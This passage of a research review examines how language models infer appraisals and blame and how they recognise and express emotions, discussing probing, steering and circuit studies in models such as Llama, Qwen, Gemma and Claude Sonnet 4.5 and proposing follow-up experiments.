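*CAREBench* contains 1,000 accounts of recent events, with the narrators' own explanations of how they saw the situation. For 500 of them, five observers also wrote how they thought the narrator saw it. The observers' explanations can differ a good deal from the narrator's. After the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother, one narrator wrote that the situation had neither helped nor hurt, while an observer, answering as the narrator, wrote that it had hurt. To change an appraisal, the researchers picked cases in which the narrator and an observer had rated it on opposite sides of the midpoint, and replaced the narrator's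 explanation with the observer's.

The models' answers tracked people's ratings most closely when the swap changed relevance or congruence (whether the situation helps or hinders the person's goals). For congruence, valence alone could explain this, because "it hurt me" is negative in almost any story. A harder test is whether changing who was responsible changes the answer from "guilty" to "angry".

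When the models had to infer the appraisals themselves, they were least accurate on accountability, control and certainty. Their typical error was 18% to 20% of the scale for the statement that the situation matters to the narrator, and 39% to 55% for the statement that someone else is responsible. Human observers also found responsibility hard to judge, with an error of 40%, compared with 22% for relevance. Relevance is easier to predict partly because nearly all narrators said that the situation mattered, so a model can do well by always agreeing.

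The narrators' explanations reduced the error in the appraisal ratings for all six models, but explanations the models wrote themselves increased it for five of them. GPT-5.2 also got worse at identifying negative emotions when given its own explanations, and its average F1 score per story fell by 0.103. The researchers noticed that models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations. The appraisal a model writes may therefore be a poor guide to the one it needs to answer well.

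Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, used more controlled stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. The 432 stories, about a game show, a business deal or a relationship, varied both players' choices, whether the main character saw the result as fair, and whom the main character held accountable. Gemma 7B, o3-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each picked from six emotions, and their answers matched the predictions of appraisal theory in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

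Unlike Shou and Guan, Yeo and Jaidka tested for interactions, though only in the models' answers. The effect of fairness on the rated emotions usually depended on the outcome of the game, while accountability had little influence. Gemma was an extreme case, rating anger as high whenever a story described the result as unfair, whatever the players had done. Yeo and Jaidka found no significant three-way interaction between outcome, fairness and accountability, and they take this to mean that the models don't determine emotions by integrating outcomes with appraisals. This conclusion is too strong, because the models are already combining the two when the effect of fairness depends on the outcome.

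They also reversed the task in 150 prompts that named the emotion and asked about the appraisals. All four models connected emotions with goal conduciveness, meaning whether the outcome served the character's goals. For example, o3-mini rated joy 2.0 points higher on it than anger. Llama's accountability ratings did not differ significantly between the six emotions. The other three models' ratings differed but did not reliably match the theory. The game may partly explain this, because both players' choices produce the result, so a betrayed player can reasonably blame the other person for cheating or themselves for trusting.

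These results are compatible with those of Tak and colleagues, who changed guilt to anger by pushing along an other-agency direction. They set the appraisal directly, whereas a model that only reads the text has to work out who was responsible and give that enough weight. A model may fail to work out who was responsible and still have a direction that can change the emotion it infers.

### Blame before and after written reasoning

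*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies how models work out responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that workers are cleaning one of the two target buildings, and lets a platoon leader choose which building to hit. The platoon leader, who knows about the workers, orders a strike on their building, and a soldier who also knows carries it out. The model rates each person's responsibility or blame as none, low, medium or high. Across 7,639 such questions, the best of 32 models, Grok 4.3, matched two psychologists' answers 58% of the time.

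The researchers examined the activations of five smaller models, looking for five ingredients of these judgments:

- intention, meaning that the person acted deliberately, even if they did not want the harm
- voluntariness, meaning that nobody forced or ordered them to act
- foreknowledge of the harm
- control, meaning the practical ability to prevent it
- an obligation to prevent it

The models reasoned in writing before giving a rating. The main probes read the hidden state that produces the rating, so they could pick up what the model had just written, for example that the general didn't know about the workers. Yu and colleagues therefore also probed the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Averaged over models, layers and ingredients, the probes were 73.8% accurate there and 71.1% accurate after the reasoning. Guessing would give 50%, so at least some of the information doesn't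 come from the written reasoning.

For the constructed stories, the researchers tested each probe on a type of event it had not seen in training. A probe trained on company and laboratory accidents therefore couldn't succeed on the military story by recognising its topic. In the three larger models, the probes at most layers also beat a classifier that used only pieces of words from the story. Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, at close to 90%. Obligation may be easy partly because the person's role always determines it in these stories, so a word like "supervisor" can reveal it.

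Next, the researchers pushed the state that produces the rating along each ingredient's direction, after removing most of that direction's overlap with the other four. A push passed only if it changed the rating as attribution theory predicts for significantly more than half of the questions, compared with each of the original answer, a random push of the same size, and a push along a direction trained on shuffled labels. At 60% of the network's depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, ingredient and question type passed, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models at 60% and 80% depth, for both responsibility and blame questions. Control passed least often.

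The random-direction and shuffled-label controls are stricter than a single placebo, but they do not resolve the "High" problem. People who act deliberately tend to get higher ratings, so a probe that reads the model's state just before the rating can partly detect intention from the rating the model is about to give. Pushing the state along the probe's direction would then raise the rating directly. Neither control would reveal this, because a random direction lacks the rating component and shuffling the labels breaks the link between intention and rating.

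The pushes at the last token of the prompt are less open to this objection, because the model still has to write its reasoning before it gives a rating. Some of them also changed the final judgment as predicted, particularly in the Llama models, but the results varied much more between models, layers and ingredients. These results are better evidence that a model uses its representation of these ingredients, but they are weaker than the main results.

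### Relevance and blame on the way to an emotion

The closest evidence on personal relevance is Shou and Guan's steering, which covers one emotion and has the placebo and prompt problems described above. Li and colleagues found no clear effect from deleting RoBERTa's neurons for how much an event concerns oneself, but a set of neurons in that model is hard to compare with a direction in chat models.

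The evidence on blame covers two halves of a possible chain, from intention and obligation to blame and from blame to emotion. Yu and colleagues changed representations of intention and obligation and observed the blame rating, but they did not ask about emotions. Tak and colleagues changed a representation of other people's responsibility and observed the emotion, but they did not test how the model had worked out who was responsible. Neither these two groups nor Shou and Guan copied the value of relevance or blame from the model's run on one story into its run on another, which would have kept the change within the range that real stories produce.

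A researcher could use the artillery story to connect the two halves. They would write one version in which the soldier knows about the workers and one in which he doesn't, then ask the model how much the soldier is to blame and what an injured worker feels towards him. Copying the foreknowledge value from the first version into the second, at the words that describe the soldier, should raise the blame rating and make "anger" a more likely answer. The researcher would then repeat the copy while holding the position along the blame direction at its original value, as in the test with the crashed car, to measure how much of the rise in anger depends on blame.

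## Recognising an emotion compared with expressing one

When a user writes "My dog died last week", a model has to choose a tone for its reply and keep it for several sentences. A warm or practical tone may be more helpful than a sad one.

A model could use one representation both to recognise the user's emotion and to set the tone of its reply. Texts about sad events often have a sad tone, so a network that learns to predict the next word would benefit from representing the two together. But a good reply often differs in emotion from the message it answers, so the model also needs some way to distinguish the user's emotion from the one its reply should express.

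Models can recognise an emotion without expressing it. Zhang and Zhong had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B reply to emotional texts, and had a larger model classify the emotion of each reply. By default, both models wrote in a professional tone that suppressed negative emotions, although probes could detect those emotions in their activations. When a prompt told the models to be emotional, they gave sad replies to more of the sad texts, but also to many texts that weren't sad. Zhang and Zhong conclude that representing an emotion is different from having a policy for expressing it. The two could still share most of the same mechanisms, with a late step that controls how much of the emotion appears in the reply.

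### Replying angrily to good news

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.2 3B that produce an emotional tone. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, which gave 480 events described without emotion words. They then used system prompts to instruct Llama to reply to every event in each of six emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust). In one case, the model had to reply angrily to the news that a brainstorming session had led to a successful product launch.

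For event $i$ and requested emotion $e$, the researchers took the state at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average over the six instructions:

$$\mathbf{d}_{i,e} = \mathbf{h}_{i,e} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'}\mathbf{h}_{i,e'}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_e$ for each emotion at each layer is the average of these differences over the events, with what the six emotions still had in common removed and the result scaled to length 1. Anything the model infers from the event alone is the same under all six instructions, so the subtraction removes it. The directions therefore describe almost nothing but the requested tone, which makes this a clean study of expression. The model never has to infer an emotion, because the prompt supplies it.

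In a plot of the unsubtracted states, the six emotions formed visible clusters from layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger lay close to disgust, and sadness close to fear. After the subtraction, however, a linear classifier could separate the six emotions perfectly at layer 0, because the first attention sublayer can copy the word "anger" from the instruction to the last token, which is enough for the classifier. The clusters at layer 9 therefore show only where the requested emotion becomes large compared with the differences between events. For this reason, it means little that layer 9 is almost the same depth at which Bollepally and colleagues' probe for inferred emotions levelled off in this model.

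### Scoring a neuron by what it adds

Instead of choosing neurons by how often they are active, Wang and colleagues ranked them by their contribution. The formula is the one given earlier for a label's logit, with the emotion's direction $\mathbf{v}_e$ in place of the label's vector:

$$c_{u,e} = n_u\,(\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{v}_e)$$

The dot product measures how well the neuron's output vector aligns with the direction. Suppose the stream has two entries and the direction for anger is (0.6, 0.8):

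| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Alignment with anger | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 1 |
| R | −2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 2 |
| S | 3 | (−0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Neuron P is the most active of the four but adds nothing to anger. Neuron R adds the most, although it would count as inactive under a rule that includes only positive activations. Deleting neuron S would increase anger in the stream.

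The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over the successful replies, then zeroed the top neurons in every layer while the model processed new events with the instruction in place. They measured the residual stream's position along the emotion's direction at each layer and summed the results. In Llama, most of the drop in this total came from zeroing the top two to four neurons per layer, or 56 to 112 in the whole network. Zeroing up to 128 per layer lowered it only a little further, and zeroing random neurons had hardly any effect.

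The result shows that the contributions are concentrated in a few neurons. It is weaker evidence that the model depends on those neurons, because some of the drop follows from how a contribution is defined. In the example, zeroing neuron R removes exactly 2 from the layer's position along the anger direction because its contribution is 2. Random neurons have contributions near zero on average, so removing them was bound to do less. The ablations were also scored only by this internal total, so the experiment would not have recorded whether a reply still sounded angry.

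The ranking can also include neurons that respond the same way to every emotion. If neuron Q had an activation of 0.5 under all six instructions, it would contribute 1 to anger every time. Ranking neurons by how much their contribution rises above its average over the six instructions would exclude such neurons.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and report the same concentration, but it is much weaker in their figures. Removing the top four neurons per layer produced only 24% to 41% of the drop from removing 128, depending on the emotion, and the total fell further when they removed 512.

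### Shared heads and separate neurons

An attention head has no single activation and output vector, so the researchers scored each head by zeroing it alone and measuring how far the residual stream moved back along the emotion's direction. In Llama, removing the few highest-scoring heads in each layer again caused most of the drop, while removing random heads caused little.

In Qwen, the selected heads differed less from random ones. Removing one random head per layer lowered the total by 129, more than removing the top-ranked head did for five of the six emotions. Removing selected heads lowered the total more than removing random heads for every emotion only when four or more heads were removed per layer. The difference was clearer when heads were strengthened. Strengthening the top-ranked head in each layer raised the total by 17 to 112, compared with 1 for a random head.

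To build a circuit for each emotion, Wang and colleagues pushed each sublayer's output along its local emotion direction and measured how far the final state moved towards a reference direction from layers 21 to 25. They then chose an average of ten components from each of the 56 sublayers, with more from those that moved the final state furthest. Circuits for different emotions overlapped on average by 0.056 in their neurons and 0.454 in their heads. The researchers infer that neurons handle particular emotions, while shared heads carry general emotional context.

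Chance could account for much of this contrast. Llama 3.2 3B has 24 heads in each layer but 8,192 neurons. If two circuits each pick 10 of 24 heads at random, about 42% of the heads in one will also be in the other, or about 26% of all the heads in either circuit. Two random sets of 10 neurons would share about 0.1%. The paper doesn't define its overlap score, but on either measure the neuron overlap is dozens of times what chance would predict, while the head overlap is less than twice what chance would predict. The exact figures depend on how many components were allocated to each sublayer.

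The method also reduces the overlap between the neuron sets. Subtracting the average over the six emotions leaves six vectors that add up to zero, so on average they point away from one another. If they have equal length, their average pairwise cosine similarity is −0.2. A neuron whose output aligns with the anger direction will therefore tend to be neutral or opposed to the other five. Lee and colleagues, who did not subtract an average, found that their anger and disgust neurons overlapped by 48%.

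Some real sharing of heads would be unsurprising, because all six prompts have the same form. A head that copies whatever follows "reply in" would help the model express every emotion without representing any of them. A simple check would be to ask the model to reply in French or in rhyme. If the shared heads mattered as much for those requests, they would be heads for following instructions about style.

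### Producing the tone without an instruction

Wang and colleagues then removed the instruction and activated each circuit directly. At the last token before the reply, they shifted every neuron and attention head in the circuit by the average amount the target emotion had changed it. The replies had the intended tone in 99.65% of cases, compared with 98.96% when they asked the model for the emotion and 91.22% with ordinary steering, which added the emotion's direction to the residual stream in layers 11 to 20.

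This is better evidence than the ablations because it measures the text the model writes. But it doesn't show that the choice of components matters, since the researchers didn't activate a random circuit of the same size and judge the replies. The comparison with steering isn't quite fair either, because the circuit covers every layer while the steering covered ten, and the two methods may have differed in strength. Surprise alone, where steering reached only 67.71%, accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap.

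GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the events, was given the target emotion and judged whether the style of each reply matched it. A judge given the target can accept a reply as disgust that it would also have accepted as anger, and the score does not penalise replies that make little sense. The researchers say they checked the judgments by hand for consistency. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) used a more informative design, in which participants rated steered texts from 0 to 7 for the target emotion, five other emotions and comprehensibility. These ratings would show whether a text expressed several emotions or had become hard to follow.

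The success in Llama did not carry over to Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of replies on new events that had the intended tone. For Qwen, the researchers doubled the strength of the circuit.

| Emotion | Llama: steering | Llama: circuit | Qwen: instruction | Qwen: steering | Qwen: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 96.0 | 100 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
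| Happiness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Fear | 96.9 | 100 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| Surprise | 67.7 | 100 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| Disgust | 93.8 | 100 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100 |

Steering towards the four negative emotions failed almost completely in Qwen. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses these emotions. That fits the contrast between positive and negative emotions, but Qwen replied angrily 95.8% of the time when prompted to, and the circuit produced disgust every time. A general suppression of negative tone would have blocked those too. The steering settings may have suited Llama better.

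Qwen's results also contain a hint that expression depends on the event the model has just read. Activating the sadness circuit worked for 95.6% of the bad events and 31.9% of the good ones. For anger, the figures were 39.4% and 7.5%. Happiness showed the reverse, with 60% for bad events and 100% for good ones. The pushes were the same, so the model's reading of the event must have helped or hindered them. Llama was too close to 100% for such a difference to appear. The two tasks may thus interact even if they use different neurons, for example because the model adds the tone suggested by the event to the one supplied by the circuit. (Disgust was at 100% for all three kinds of event, so the effect isn't universal.)

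Expression may also rely on recognition once the reply has begun. The researchers changed activations only at the token before the reply, so the emotion in later words had to come from that token or from the words already written. A model that has started with "How dare they" can continue angrily just by recognising the anger in those words. Blocking attention to the altered token after the first few words would show how much of the reply depends on this recognition.

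### Emotion directions across the depth of Claude

The two tasks could also differ by layer. Earlier layers might plausibly track the emotion of the text a model is reading, while later layers track the emotion of the text to come. Sofroniew and colleagues provide evidence on layer depth in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic. They extracted directions for 171 emotions by averaging the model's activations over 205,200 short stories.

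Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B and compared the results with the originals. Sofroniew and colleagues had based their main analysis on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude. There, the directions varied most along an axis that correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, which is how activated or calm an emotion is. The pattern of similarities between the emotions was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onwards, but arousal lay in a mixture of the second and third axes that changed with the layer.

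Gemma's 46 layers divide more sharply. Hollowell compared the pattern of similarities at each layer with the pattern at layer 31. The match was about 0.89 in the first half of the network, rose to 0.98 across layers 22 to 26, and reached 0.999 in layers 27 to 34. The token vectors that enter the first layer already gave a match of 0.88, so the first half of the network changed the pattern very little. The layers mainly built up arousal, whose correlation with human ratings was 0.18 before the first layer, changed sign several times before layer 27, and reached 0.67 at layer 31.

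*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for pleasantness in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using nine stories per emotion from each model. The table shows how strongly the largest axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness.

| Model (layers) | Earlier layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (46) | about 0.47 in layers 0 to 21 | about 0.74 in layers 27 to 40 |
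| Apertus-8B (32) | near 0 until about layer 17 | above 0.60 at layer 21, highest at 0.72 or 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (42) | highest at 0.79 or 0.83, around layers 13 to 16 | near 0 by layer 18, then about 0.2 |

Where the table gives two values, there is one for each set of stories. The late figures for Gemma 4 are for the stories by Apertus. The paper gives the peak for those stories as layer 13 in one place and layer 16 in another.

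Gemma 4 probably still represents pleasantness at layer 18, but along some smaller axis, since Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of its emotions stayed similar throughout the network. The measure captures only the largest difference between the emotions, so it can miss pleasantness when another difference is larger. Radwan's search for valence has the same weakness. The measure may also miss pleasantness in the early layers of Apertus, since even averaged token vectors carried some in Gemma 2. A probe trained on the ratings at each layer would distinguish a loss of information from a change in which difference is largest.

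None of these depth profiles shows whether early layers represent the emotion of the text being read and later layers that of the text to come. Both replications averaged activations over stories that each convey one emotion throughout, so the text already read and the text still to come usually have the same emotion. At around layer 23, Gemma 2's emotion vectors start to favour their own names in the output vocabulary. This is compatible with such a division, but a vector can resemble an output word without helping to choose the next one.

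A conversation between a furious customer and a calm assistant would help test whether early layers represent the emotion a model recognises and later layers the one it is about to express. At the colon after "Assistant:", the model has just processed an angry message and is about to generate a calm reply. If the layers divide this way, the anger direction should be strong at the colon in early layers, then weaken as the calm direction strengthens in later ones. The pattern should reverse with a calm customer and an irritable assistant.

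### The same directions on both tasks

Most studies test their neurons or directions on either recognition or expression, not both. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as a way to control emotional expression, but they measured whether it changed how the model classified a sentence. Tak and colleagues also tested their emotion vectors on the labels the model gave. Wang and colleagues tested their circuits on the model's replies and did not ask it to name anyone's emotion.

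Some evidence suggests that directions for recognising emotion can also change the tone of the text a model writes. Radford and colleagues found an early example, a sentiment unit that could both classify reviews and control the sentiment of new ones. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) took directions from emotion probes and shifted a model's hidden states along the axis between joy and anger. Three raters who didn't know the intended emotion all agreed that the tone had changed as planned. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones became garbled profanity. The direction can therefore influence expression, but the garbling makes it unclear whether the model normally uses that direction to write angry text.

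Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied the same link in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They used a trained module that shifts how a model perceives a text's emotion while preserving the text's meaning, and they show examples of texts rewritten this way. The examples suggest that a change in perception can carry over into writing, but they can't establish how reliably it does.

Steering may work at earlier layers for expressing an emotion than for recognising one. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that steering changed the tone of generated text at layer 9 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 7 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, both in the first quarter of the network. Tak and colleagues could change the inferred label only from about the middle. However, the studies used different models and vectors, and nobody has compared the two outcomes for one vector at the same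 layers.

Bollepally and colleagues derived emotion directions at layer 11 from descriptions of emotional situations. They then used the same directions to measure how closely the user's message and the model's reply aligned with the target emotion. They measured the reply both as a whole and token by token as the model produced it, so they could trace how an emotion faded or grew. These measurements can't show whether the model uses the directions to write, because a sad text would align with a direction for sadness whichever mechanism had produced it.

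In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong compared emotion directions taken from short passages that a model read with directions taken from the middle of stories that it wrote on request. The directions from writing were more distinct from one another in all seven models that allowed a comparison. The story requests named the emotion, as Wang and colleagues' instructions did, so the greater distinctness may reflect an easier task. Jeong also used three passages per emotion for reading but ten stories for writing.

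In a follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong tested whether the reading and writing methods place the same emotions close together, for example whether afraid is nearer to nervous than to proud. Their patterns correlated at only 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. But two ways of extracting directions from writing, which differed in details such as the prompts, the layer and the token position, agreed even less, at 0.019 and 0.033. The low correlations between reading and writing are therefore not strong evidence that the two use separate mechanisms.

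Several of those details also differed between reading and writing, so the low correlations can't be attributed to the task. In Mistral, storing the model's numbers less precisely during writing was enough on its own to raise the agreement with reading from 0.091 to 0.409. Even a high correlation wouldn't have shown that reading and writing use the same directions, because two sets of directions can be arranged the same way relative to one another and still point to different parts of the residual stream.

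The closest test of the same components on both tasks used the vision-language models discussed earlier. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues strengthened heads and neurons they had identified using a writing task, the model also became better at recognising emotions in film frames, with a modest advantage over strengthening random components. Some components that help the model write emotionally therefore seem to help it recognise emotion too. However, the recognition task also required the model to write a description, so these components may have helped by making emotional words more likely.

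An experiment in Llama 3.2 3B could avoid that problem. The researcher would delete Wang and colleagues' anger neurons while the model reads crowd-enVENT stories and answers with a number whose meaning changes from prompt to prompt, as in the speech experiments. The same deletion would also need to make angry replies sound less angry, an effect the original ablations never measured. The researcher would then run both tests on a second set of neurons, chosen for their effect on the numbered answers. If each set damaged only its own task, and random sets with equally large contributions damaged neither, the model would have separate neurons for recognising anger and expressing it. If either set damaged both tasks but not an unrelated one, the two abilities would share at least part of their mechanism.
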